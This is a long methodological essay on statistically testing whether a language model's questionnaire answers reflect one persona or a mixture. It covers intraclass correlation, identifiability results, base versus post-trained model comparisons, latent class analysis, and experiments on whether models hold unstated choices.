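The intraclass correlation measures this pattern. The probability of agreeing is 0.9 in half the conversations and 0.1 in the rest, so its variance between conversations is 0.4² = 0.16. Chance adds a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within each conversation. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share that comes from differences between conversations:

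ρ = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64.

It is also the correlation between any two of the ten statements. For the indifferent persona, this correlation is zero because conversations differ only by chance.

The effect on the total number of agreements is large. With n statements, each with variance 0.25, the variance of the total is

n × 0.25 × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For ten statements, the variance in the number of agreements is 16.9 with two personas and 2.5 with the indifferent one. The standard deviations are about 4.1 and 1.6 agreements, so a few dozen conversations should make the difference obvious.

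If the tester instead presents each statement in a fresh conversation, the difference disappears. Every conversation starts at even odds between A and B, so one answer carries no information about another. The total then has a variance of 2.5 in both cases, however often the tester repeats the questionnaire. Shao and colleagues collected their data this way. This design prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it also removes the joint distribution of answers, which is where this kind of mixture would show.

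Averages from fresh conversations can still limit how large a mixture of personas could be. If a model agrees with a statement 98% of the time, personas that agree with it at most 10% of the time can account for only about 2% of conversations. An average near 50% would allow such personas a much larger share.

A low intraclass correlation doesn't rule out several personas either. If A agrees 60% of the time and B 40%, ρ is only 0.04 and the variance of the total rises from 2.5 to just 3.4. The measure also misses rare personas. If an indifferent persona answers in 99% of conversations and A in the remaining 1%, ρ is about 0.006, which is very hard to tell from zero. The tester should then look at extreme scores. In 10,000 conversations, the model would agree with all ten statements in about 10 of the 9,900 with the indifferent persona and about 35 of the 100 with A.

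### Two personas or a whole range

A high intraclass correlation shows that conversations differ, but not that they fall into groups. The model's personas might range from very withdrawn to very outgoing, with no natural place to divide them.

To compare the two possibilities fairly, suppose the probability of agreeing varies between conversations according to a beta distribution, which is commonly used for quantities between 0 and 1. If both its parameters equal a, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1/(4(2a + 1)), so setting a to 0.28125 gives a variance of 0.16, the same as for A and B. Most personas in this range still lean strongly one way, but in about 22% of conversations the probability of agreeing is between 0.25 and 0.75.

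| Ten answers in one conversation | One indifferent persona | Two personas | A range of personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each statement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Variance of the total | 2.5 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Exactly five agreements | 24.6% | 0.15% | 4.1% |
| All ten answers the same | 0.2% | 34.9% | 51.8% |

The average, the correlation and the variance don't distinguish the last two columns. The middle of the distribution is more informative, because A and B are each unlikely to agree exactly five times out of ten, while moderate personas do so quite often. In 100 conversations, the chance of at least one five-five split is 98% for the range and only 14% for the two personas.

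If a model's personality turns out to vary over a continuous range, there is no definite number of personas behind its average. It would still be wrong to call the model uniformly moderate, since most of its conversations would be far from the average.

### How many answers a tester needs

A model is identifiable if knowing exactly how often each answer, or combination of answers, occurs would leave only one possible explanation. More conversations cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable, because the tester would only learn the same ambiguous frequencies more precisely.

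One answer per conversation is never enough to identify a mixture. An agreement rate of 50% could come from A and B in equal shares. It could also come from a persona that agrees 60% of the time in four fifths of conversations and one that agrees 10% of the time in the rest, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Infinitely many other combinations give the same rate, as does the single indifferent persona.

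Two answers per conversation can show that a mixture exists. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) explains the principle with coins. If you flip each of many coins twice and each of the four possible results comes up about a quarter of the time, almost all the coins must be nearly fair. With personas A and B, the model would agree both times in 41% of conversations, well above a quarter.

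But two answers don't reveal what the personas are. The same frequencies would arise if 25 of every 41 conversations involved a persona that agrees 82% of the time, and the other 16 involved one that never agrees. The average would be (25/41) × 0.82 = 0.5, and the chance of two agreements would be (25/41) × 0.82² = 0.41, as before. A third answer distinguishes the two explanations, because A and B would produce three agreements in 36.5% of conversations, and the alternative pair in 33.6%.

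Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove the general result using a theorem by Kruskal. Suppose there are r personas and three items. For each item, make a table with one row per persona, listing how likely that persona is to give each answer. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number k such that any k rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row among them is a weighted sum of the others. If the three ranks are I₁, I₂ and I₃, and

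I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the frequencies of all combinations of answers determine each persona's share and answer probabilities. For two personas the ranks must add up to 6. An agree/disagree item has rank 2 if the personas agree with it at different rates and rank 1 if they agree equally often, so all three items have to separate the personas.

More personas generally need more items. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 agree/disagree items are enough for r personas, where the brackets mean rounding up. That gives five items for three or four personas, and seven for five to eight. Fewer items can be enough if each has more answer options. For example, three items on a five-point scale are enough for up to five personas.

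The ten-item example is a harder case, because its statements all separate the personas in the same way. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that m personas then need 2m − 1 answers per conversation, and that one fewer is not always enough. Two personas still need three answers, but four need seven. A tester looking for several personas should therefore ask about different topics, not just about sociability in ten different ways.

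These results hold only under certain conditions:

- Once the persona is fixed, the answers must be independent of each other.
- The tester must know how many personas there are, or at least the largest number there could be.
- The results of Allman and colleagues hold for almost all answer probabilities, with some exceptions, such as two personas that answer every item alike.
- The mathematics never determines the personas' names, so the tester has to decide which one to call "outgoing".

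Having more independent frequencies than unknowns does not guarantee that the personas can be identified, so the conditions still need to be checked. Allman and colleagues describe a case with three personas and four agree/disagree items in which infinitely many sets of personas fit the same frequencies, even though there are 15 independent frequencies and only 14 unknowns.

Needing to know the number of personas in advance is a serious limitation here, because that number is what the tester wants to find out. For any three answers in a conversation, the range of personas in the table gives exactly the same probabilities as A and B. Such matches occur because, as Tian and colleagues explain, a tester can learn only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ from t answers, where p is the probability of agreeing in a given conversation. The first three averages are the same for A and B as for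 the range, but they differ from the fourth onwards. With four answers, the model would agree exactly twice in 4.9% of conversations for A and B and in 9.7% for the range.

In principle, four answers are enough to confirm that A and B are the only personas. They determine the average of (p − 0.9)²(p − 0.1)², which is zero only if every conversation has a p of exactly 0.9 or 0.1. But real frequencies are never exact, so a tester could not rule out a narrow spread around each value.

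When the set of personas is unknown, the length of each conversation limits how much a tester can learn. Tian and colleagues prove that with t answers per conversation, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many conversations the tester collects. The error is the average distance the estimated agreement rates would have to move to match the true ones. The limit is 0.125 with two answers and 0.025 with ten.

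### When the model copies its own answers

Longer conversations have a cost, because they make it harder to satisfy the condition that answers be independent once the persona is fixed. A language model reads its own earlier answers before giving the next one, and it may repeat them simply because repetition is common in text. Suppose a model with no personas at all agrees with probability

(0.28125 + agreements so far) / (0.5625 + answers so far).

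It agrees with the first statement half the time. After one "agree", the probability of agreeing again rises to 1.28125 / 1.5625 = 0.82, the same as for A and B. This process is called a Pólya urn, after a scheme in which each ball drawn from an urn goes back with another of the same colour. Over any number of statements, it produces exactly the same frequencies as the range of personas in the table, so no analysis of these answers can tell the two apart.

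The tester has to change the questions instead. If half of the statements describe enjoying solitude, an outgoing persona should agree with one half and disagree with the other, while a model that copies its last answer would agree with both. Reversed statements also expose a yea-sayer, who would otherwise look like persona A. The tester can also begin the conversation with a lively anecdote that contains no agreements or disagreements. This should raise the first answer above 0.5 if the model infers a persona from the text, but not if it only copies its earlier answers, because it has not given any yet.

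## Choosing the model to test: before or after post-training

These calculations work for any model that answers questions, but most chatbots exist in at least two versions, one before post-training and one after. Suppose a base model answers as an outgoing persona in half of its conversations and as a withdrawn one in the rest, and post-training turns it into an Assistant that always answers 3. A tester who gives the base model ten statements per conversation will find a high intraclass correlation and correctly conclude that it has several personas. With the same statements, the tester will correctly find only one persona in the Assistant, even though both models average 3.

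Post-training often changes the average too. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), post-trained models typically scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness than base models and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their scores also varied less under repeated prompting on five of six traits. The paper interprets this as less noise from the prompt, but a model that switched between fewer personas would also vary less.

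### Base models and Assistants as stand-ins for people

Kang and colleagues compared how base models and their post-trained versions write a person's next turn in a real conversation. They list seven pairs of open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and give full results for six. The conversations came from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI systems (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets in which people arrange a booking (MultiWOZ) or plan a trip (DialOp). Each model wrote eight continuations for each context.

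The first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average −log(probability) per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. A good model of human dialogue should have similar perplexities on human text and on its own text. The table gives the Reddit results for three of the pairs.

| Model | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text | MAUVE | Distinct replies out of eight |
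|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

Post-training changed Mistral much less than the Qwen models, so its effect depends on who did it and how.

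MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are. A program converts every utterance into a list of numbers that represents its content, sorts these into bins of similar utterances, and counts the share of human text (P) and model text (Q) in each bin. It then compares both with blends of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R),

where the sum runs over the bins. KL(P‖R) is large when people write things that the model rarely writes, and KL(Q‖R) is large in the opposite case. The program turns each divergence into a score, exp(−c × KL), where c is a fixed constant, and plots one score against the other as λ goes from 0 to 1. MAUVE is the area under this curve. A value of 1 means that the measure cannot tell the two collections apart.

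If half of the human replies are lively and half are curt, a model that writes only lukewarm replies gets a MAUVE score close to 0, while one that writes lively and curt replies equally often scores 1. But Kang and colleagues used one reply per context for each calculation, so the score only measures how common each kind of reply is overall. A model with a single erratic persona that is lively half the time and curt the other half would also score 1, so a high score does not show that a base model represents separate people.

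The last column of the table is the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the eight continuations differ in meaning. All six base models scored between 6.2 and 6.5 on Reddit, and their post-trained versions scored between 3.3 and 5.1. Because the researchers removed exact duplicates before scoring, the real loss of variety may be larger.

Post-trained models also behaved oddly when simulating people. In the trip-planning conversations, each simulated traveller had a private list of wishes. When asked how they were doing, the human and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model said it was good, then immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

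This comparison calls for caution because the prompt changed along with the model. The base models received a plain transcript ending in the speaker's name, while the post-trained models received an instruction to continue as the user. The base models' advantage also depended on the type of conversation. On MultiWOZ, the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B had a slightly higher MAUVE score than its base model, 0.75 against 0.71.

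*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger study, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Greater certainty alone does not explain the gap, because a model that had only become more certain would still pick the most common human answer at least as often as before, and the post-trained models picked it less often.

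### A thousand assigned personas

Even if a finished Assistant has one default character, a tester can ask it to play others. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight post-trained models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. They found that the simulated populations varied much less than the human one, or varied in the wrong way, and called this persona collapse.

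They treat each set of 44 answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and measure three things:

- **Coverage** is the share of people who have at least one simulated persona nearby, where "nearby" means within the distance to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour.
- **Clustering** compares the distance a from random locations to the nearest persona with the distance b from each persona to its nearest neighbour, using H = a/(a + b), with both distances summed over many points. Randomly scattered points give about 0.5. Tight clusters make b small and push H towards 1.
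- **Dimensionality** measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions.

| Population | Coverage | Clustering | Dimensionality | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | not measured |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.51 |
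| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.34 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.28 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.17 |

No single measure would have been enough. For 80% of the people, Qwen3-4B had a persona that came close, but its personas differed from one another in about half as many ways as the people did. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role play, did very well on clustering and dimensionality, but almost none of its personas resembled a real respondent. CoSER-Llama-8B answered 3 on 83.7% of the personality items but used the widest range of answers of any model on a set of moral dilemmas, so a tester who had seen only the personality questionnaire would have badly underestimated its variety.

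Xiao and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation from a different task, in which each persona wrote three self-introductions. It measures how much of the variation in seven features of the writing came from differences between personas. For MiniMax-M2-Her the share was 17%, so two introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by two different personas. All four role-play models scored below all four general-purpose ones. Qwen3-4B scored highest, but it did so by writing introductions that followed a rigid template, so a high score does not guarantee rich characters.

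Clusters in these answers are also poor evidence of personas that the model learned from its training text, because a tester could easily mistake labels in the prompts for natural groups. The prompts assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each trait, and the models that followed these labels most closely also exaggerated them. Their "high" and "low" personas differed by more than 6 standard deviations on average, while psychologists call a difference of 2 huge.

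Xiao and colleagues did not test base models, because base models do not reliably follow instructions to play a persona. Their results therefore cannot show how much post-training contributed to the collapse. A fair comparison would have to give the base model a sample of each persona's writing to continue, instead of a description of the persona.

### Describing variety without producing it

An Assistant that never varies may have lost its knowledge of how people differ, or it may have kept that knowledge but stopped using it when answering. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found strong evidence that the knowledge often remains, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

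In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 20 opinion-survey questions under each of five personas, with each of the 100 combinations repeated 50 times at temperature 1. In 57 combinations, all 50 answers were the same. In another 23, one answer came up more than 90% of the time.

Each persona was only a sentence listing race, sex, age, education, income and party. Like the description of a shy accountant, that sentence fits many different people, so a mixture should give different answers in different calls, even though one real person asked the same question 50 times would probably repeat themselves.

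A simpler task leaves less room for interpretation. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200. But when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it gave 70% and 30% correctly.

They measured errors with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always answering A in the 70/30 task gives a distance of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. They also compared GPT-4o with real American respondents on 100 survey questions. Pooling one answer from each of 100 personas gave an average distance of 0.46, while asking the model to describe the population's answers gave 0.22.

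Raising the temperature barely helps. In the 70/30 task, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of A and B was 14.75. Sampling at temperature T divides this number by T. A 70/30 split needs log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so T would have to be about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Post-training made the OLMo-2 models worse at matching requested distributions. The average distance from those distributions was 0.24 for the base model and rose after every stage, to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. Further training on ordinary code did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. The severity also varies between post-trained models. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in every call, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time.

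So a model may retain knowledge of variety that its answers don't show. Some of that variety can return without retraining. When Jang and colleagues randomly reordered the answer options, reworded the questions and moved the persona description within the prompt, the error on the survey questions fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also matched the real differences more closely, so the added variety was not just noise.

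However, a model can describe a population without having learned the personas of its members. It might know the statistic that 30% of people dislike parties and still be unable to write convincingly as one of them. When GPT-4o listed 20 "samples" in one reply, it put them in almost the same order each time, so it was reproducing a distribution it knew rather than drawing 20 answers. To show that a withdrawn persona survived post-training, a tester would need a series of answers that fit together as a withdrawn person's would.

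### How much of a base model's variety is noise?

Not all of the variety in a base model's output comes from different personas. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes write text that doesn't belong in the conversation, and that they can lose track of a speaker's intentions in long conversations. The models also have trouble leaving out knowledge that a particular speaker wouldn't have.

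Both drift and stray text can mislead the tests in the previous section. If a base model answers as an outgoing person four times and then drifts into someone else, the answers within that conversation agree less and the intraclass correlation falls, so the tester may miss personas that are present. If the model starts producing a spam page and repeats one number to the end, that conversation will differ sharply from the others even though no persona is involved.

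The perplexity results suggest that the amount of noise is substantial. A model's average loss on human text cannot be lower than the entropy of human text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. Its average loss on its own samples is its own entropy. So when a model finds human text less surprising than its own,

entropy of human text ≤ loss on human text < entropy of the model's text,

and the model's writing must be more unpredictable than people's. This was the case in 26 of the 30 combinations of base model and conversation type that Kang and colleagues report. The inference is rough, because the figures are averages per token over utterances of different lengths, and some of the conversations may have been in the training data. Still, it does not fit well with the idea that a base model's variety simply mirrors human variety.

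One possible remedy is to filter the text. Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model choose one without editing it. On MultiWOZ, this raised MAUVE from 0.67 to 0.87 when Mistral-24B wrote the candidates, as one would expect if the filter mostly removed noise. When the base version of Qwen3-14B wrote them, MAUVE fell from 0.71 to 0.40, so the filter can evidently remove human variety as well.

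When a task has right answers, researchers can measure how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models and compared the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the loss on a set of short programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. The rest came from making fewer errors. A personality question has no right answer, so researchers can't divide the variety in a personality score this way.

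Karouzos and colleagues also show that post-trained models can differ greatly from one another. Across 15 tasks, the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3 kept 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, while versions post-trained only with reinforcement learning, without example dialogues or preference training, kept 93%.

### Choosing a model and reporting the choice

Two tests of the same base and post-trained models can disagree, so choosing the right version is not enough. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave both versions identical plain-text prompts containing one student's answers to a questionnaire. They first found directions in the network's activity that separate high from low scorers on each of 16 traits, then compared the similarities between these directions with the correlations between the traits among 272 Taiwanese students.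 The match was 0.66 for the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B and only 0.13 for its base model. They also trained a linear readout to predict the students' other answers from the network's activity, and on this test the two versions scored almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.82.

Neither result is conclusive. Taken alone, the first suggests that the base model barely represents how traits go together, but its method may miss structure that a base model stores differently. The second suggests that post-training changed little, but its method learns from the students' own answers, which can supply some of the structure it finds.

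*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that base models cannot reliably write an answer on a numbered scale, so it gives the base and post-trained versions of a model the same plain prompt, reads off the probability of each numbered option, and averages over both orders of the options. This makes the comparison fairer but can change the result. In four post-trained models, the correlation between value profiles from this method and those from written answers ranged from 0.54 to 0.98.

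The choice of model should follow from the question:

| Question | Model to test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What character do users normally meet? | The post-trained model, in its chat format and with its default settings | Treating one steady character as proof that the network learned no others |
| Which personas did the model learn from its training text? | The base model, continuing documents or conversations | Counting drift and stray text as personas |
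| Did post-training suppress, merge or add personas? | Both versions, and any saved in between, with the same prompts and scoring | Mistaking a difference in how well the test works for a difference in personas |
| Can users bring out other personas? | The post-trained model, in many different contexts | Mistaking labels in the prompt for personas the model had learned |

If a company has not released the base model, outsiders can answer only the first and last of these questions directly. Another company's base model, or a smaller one from the same family, is a poor substitute. This also limits work on open models. Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes.

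Testers should publish the exact model version they used, along with the prompt format, the sampling settings and the number of questions in each conversation. They should also say whether the model wrote its answers or they read the answers from its probabilities, and how they handled unusable replies. Other people could then test a claim such as "the base version of Qwen2.5-14B shows several personas when it continues Reddit threads, and the post-trained version shows one in its default chat format", whereas "Qwen2.5-14B has several personas" is too vague to check.

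## Testing whether the answers in one conversation come from one persona

A tester can look for several personas in a model by giving it the same questionnaire in many conversations and grouping the answers by conversation. The grouping is needed because a mixture of personas shows in how the answers vary together across conversations. The test needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial chatbots as well as open models.

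### The procedure

1. Begin every conversation with the same short prompt, which explains how to answer and assigns no name, age, politics or other persona. Telling the model to "answer as an AI" also counts as assigning one. Turn off any memory feature that could carry answers over from earlier conversations.
2. Put the whole questionnaire to the model in each conversation, one statement at a time, so that it reads its earlier answers before giving the next. Keep the temperature constant and above zero.
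3. Shuffle the statements afresh for each conversation.
4. Word half of the statements on each trait in reverse.
5. As a control, ask every statement equally often in a fresh conversation of its own.
6. Calculate the correlations between items across conversations, and plot the distribution of total scores.
7. Fit statistical models with one, two, three or more personas to some of the conversations, and see which model best predicts the rest.

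Shuffling the statements matters because answers can drift. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues had five models fill in a 44-item questionnaire about study habits and noticed that the answers often drifted towards the end. In a fixed order, this drift would always affect the same statements, so the answers to them would correlate even without a persona.

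The control shows what unrelated answers would look like. *CAPE* (2025) similarly compares personality items asked in isolation with items asked with the earlier exchanges kept in the conversation. The tester can pick one control answer to each statement at random, add them up, and repeat thousands of times. If very high and very low totals are more common in the real conversations than in these random sets, something within each conversation links the answers.

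Comparing averages also helps, because in a true mixture a statement gets the same average answer whether it comes first or last. If the full questionnaire gives a different average from the control, earlier answers are probably shifting later ones in one direction.

### Correlations, totals and classes

The variance of the total scores does not by itself show whether conversations differ from one another. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) ran questionnaires 100 times on each model and used the variance of the totals, which ranged from 0.97 to 14.62, to measure instability. But a variance of 10 could come from 40 unrelated agree/disagree answers, each split evenly, or from ten evenly split answers with an intraclass correlation of one third. Only the second case suggests a difference between conversations.

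Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well a questionnaire hangs together, takes this into account. For r items,

α = r/(r − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total).

It is 0 when the answers are unrelated and approaches 1 when they all move together. In the earlier ten-item example with an outgoing and a withdrawn persona, it is 0.95 within conversations and 0 in the control.

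To find out whether the conversations fall into groups, the tester can use latent class analysis, a method from survey research. It assumes that each conversation belongs to one of K unseen classes and that answers within a class are unrelated to each other. The probability of a whole set of answers is then

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × P(y₁ | k) × … × P(y_J | k),

where πₖ is the share of conversations in class k. Near-duplicate statements break the assumption, because "I like parties" and "I enjoy parties" will get the same answer from almost anyone, and the analysis may invent a class to explain the match.

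A model with K classes and J agree/disagree statements has KJ + K − 1 parameters, which must be estimated from only 2ᴶ − 1 independent response-pattern frequencies. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) used five yes/no items, which give 31 frequencies. Five classes would have required 29 parameters and six would have required 35, so the study mainly compared models with one to four classes.

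Adding classes always improves the fit to the conversations used for fitting, so the comparison has to use conversations left out of the fit. In the ten-item example, moving from one class to two lowers the average loss on a new conversation from 10 bits to about 5.7, which would be hard to miss. But if the outgoing persona answers in only 1% of conversations and an indifferent one answers in the rest, the improvement is about 0.005 bits per conversation. A thousand held-out conversations would yield about 5 bits, nearly all from about ten of them, so it makes sense to read the most extreme transcripts as well.

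Survey conventions can also hide a rare persona. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of human respondents, required every class to contain more than 5% of the sample. This rule helps avoid mistaking noise for a social group, but it would discard any persona rarer than that, even a distinctive one. A smooth range of personas can look like several classes, so the tester should include a statistical model with a continuous trait in the comparison.

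### How many conversations to run

If a persona answers in a fraction w of conversations, the chance that N independent conversations all miss it is (1 − w)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of including it at least once,

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − w),

rounded up, or roughly 3/w. A persona that appears in 1% of conversations needs 299, and one that appears in 0.1% needs 2,995.

These numbers are minimums, because the formula assumes that the tester recognises the persona whenever it appears. In the ten-item example, the outgoing persona agrees with all ten statements in only 35% of its conversations. If the tester looks only for that sign, finding a persona present in 1% of conversations takes 858 conversations. One conversation is also not enough to describe a persona. For a 95% chance of collecting at least ten conversations with this persona, the tester needs about 1,570 in total.

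### The twenty-questions test

If the answers within each conversation are consistent with one persona, the model might have adopted that persona before its first answer, or the first few answers might have established it, because the model reads them when it writes later ones.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions that distinguishes these possibilities. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If regenerating that reply produces a different object that also fits, the chatbot had not chosen an object at the start.

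The same test works for personas. The tester stops a conversation after a few statements, regenerates the rest of the questionnaire many times from that point, and repeats this from different points in other conversations. If the earlier answers alone determine the persona, versions regenerated from near the beginning should differ widely, and those regenerated from later points should agree more. In the ten-item example, two versions come from the same persona 50% of the time before any answer, 82% after one answer, and 98% after two agreements. If the persona were fixed in advance, all versions of one conversation would come from the same persona, even those regenerated from the beginning.

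A persona fixed in advance would have to be stored somewhere. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) lists the places where a chatbot could keep an unstated choice. The network's weights are the same for every user. The server also keeps intermediate results from processing the conversation, but these depend only on the text and the weights, so they hold nothing extra. That leaves text the user cannot see, such as private reasoning kept between turns or a note saved with a software tool. Shanahan and colleagues also mention a hidden monologue as a simple way for a chatbot to commit to an object.

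When an open model runs without hidden text, only the visible conversation can carry a persona from one answer to the next, so the result of the test is known beforehand. The test is more useful on commercial products, which may keep private reasoning or insert their own instructions. The tester then has to use the product's regenerate button, because pasting the visible text into a new conversation would leave out the hidden text.

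### Do models hold unstated choices?

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers over the ten possibilities. Every run had the same text up to that question, so each model's internal state was also the same, and no run could have contained a choice of its own. When the prompt instead stated a secret choice, the models reported it reliably, giving it about 99.9% of the probability.

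Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, ran a version of the twenty-questions test on four open models. After four turns of Hangman, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. Across Hangman and a similar game in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness, the models passed in 2% to 26% of runs. Letting the models keep their private reasoning between turns made an early commitment possible but did not guarantee it. They then passed in 82% to 98% of Hangman runs, but in only 16% to 82% of runs of the illness game.

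Some simpler tests are easy to misread. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and asked, in separate conversations, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model picks one number each time, the rates of "yes" must add up to 1. For eleven models they added up to less than 0.05. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, mostly because it said yes to 7 about 60% of the time. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the near match for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

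Counting contradictions is also a poor test of whether a model has chosen an object. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%, so most of the contradictions can't have come from the lack of a chosen object. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that ends a twenty-questions game at the first contradiction, likewise measures how well a model tracks its earlier answers, not whether it chose a word.

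A transcript with no contradictions doesn't prove that a choice was made early either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a game in which a player tries to guess a secret five-digit number from hints. One host fixed a number at the start, while the other based each hint on a number picked at random from those still possible. The player needed 5.92 guesses on average against both, and their transcripts provably have exactly the same distribution. ChatGPT's voice mode did worse than this ideal host, contradicting itself in all five games played in November 2026.

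There is also evidence that models settle some things before writing them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites work showing that Claude plans a rhyme before completing the line of a poem, and studies how models encode a decision before they begin to reason about it. This is compatible with the other results, because a plan of this kind depends on the text so far and cannot differ between conversations with identical text. A model might strongly favour a withdrawn persona before its first answer, but it would favour that persona equally in every conversation that started with the same prompt.

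### Evidence from simulated surveys

The largest body of data on whole sets of answers comes from studies that use models in place of survey respondents. Most of these studies assign each simulated respondent a profile, such as an age, a job and a party. The profile alone can produce the differences between respondents, so these studies cannot show which personas a model adopts unprompted. They do show how often answers that are realistic for each question are unrealistic in combination.

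*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making the small model phi-3 answer like ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They collected 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning on text by members of each group brought the answer frequencies closer to the real ones than describing the group in the prompt did. The prompt did slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions, but neither method came close to the human pattern. These correlations are between group averages, so they don't show how answers vary within a group.

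Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, isolated the effect of seeing earlier answers by training one version of Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions separately and another to answer them in sequence. On new questions from a European survey of values, Cronbach's alpha differed from the human value by an average of 0.36 for the version that answered separately and 0.08 for the sequential version. But the sequential version's answer frequencies were less accurate, with an average error of 0.044 against 0.024, where 0 is a perfect match. The same trade-off appeared in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Seeing earlier answers therefore links a model's answers but also distorts their averages, which is a good reason to run the control.

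Simulated opinions can also be too closely linked. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the demographic profiles of real respondents to three American surveys. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. For the two open models, the researchers drew each answer separately from the model's probabilities, so the profiles alone must have produced those correlations.

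Raising the temperature or adding life stories weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each respondent less consistent. On Qwen, agreement between repeated answers fell to 33–59% of the human level. A tester who raises the temperature to bring out rare personas could therefore make every persona harder to recognise.

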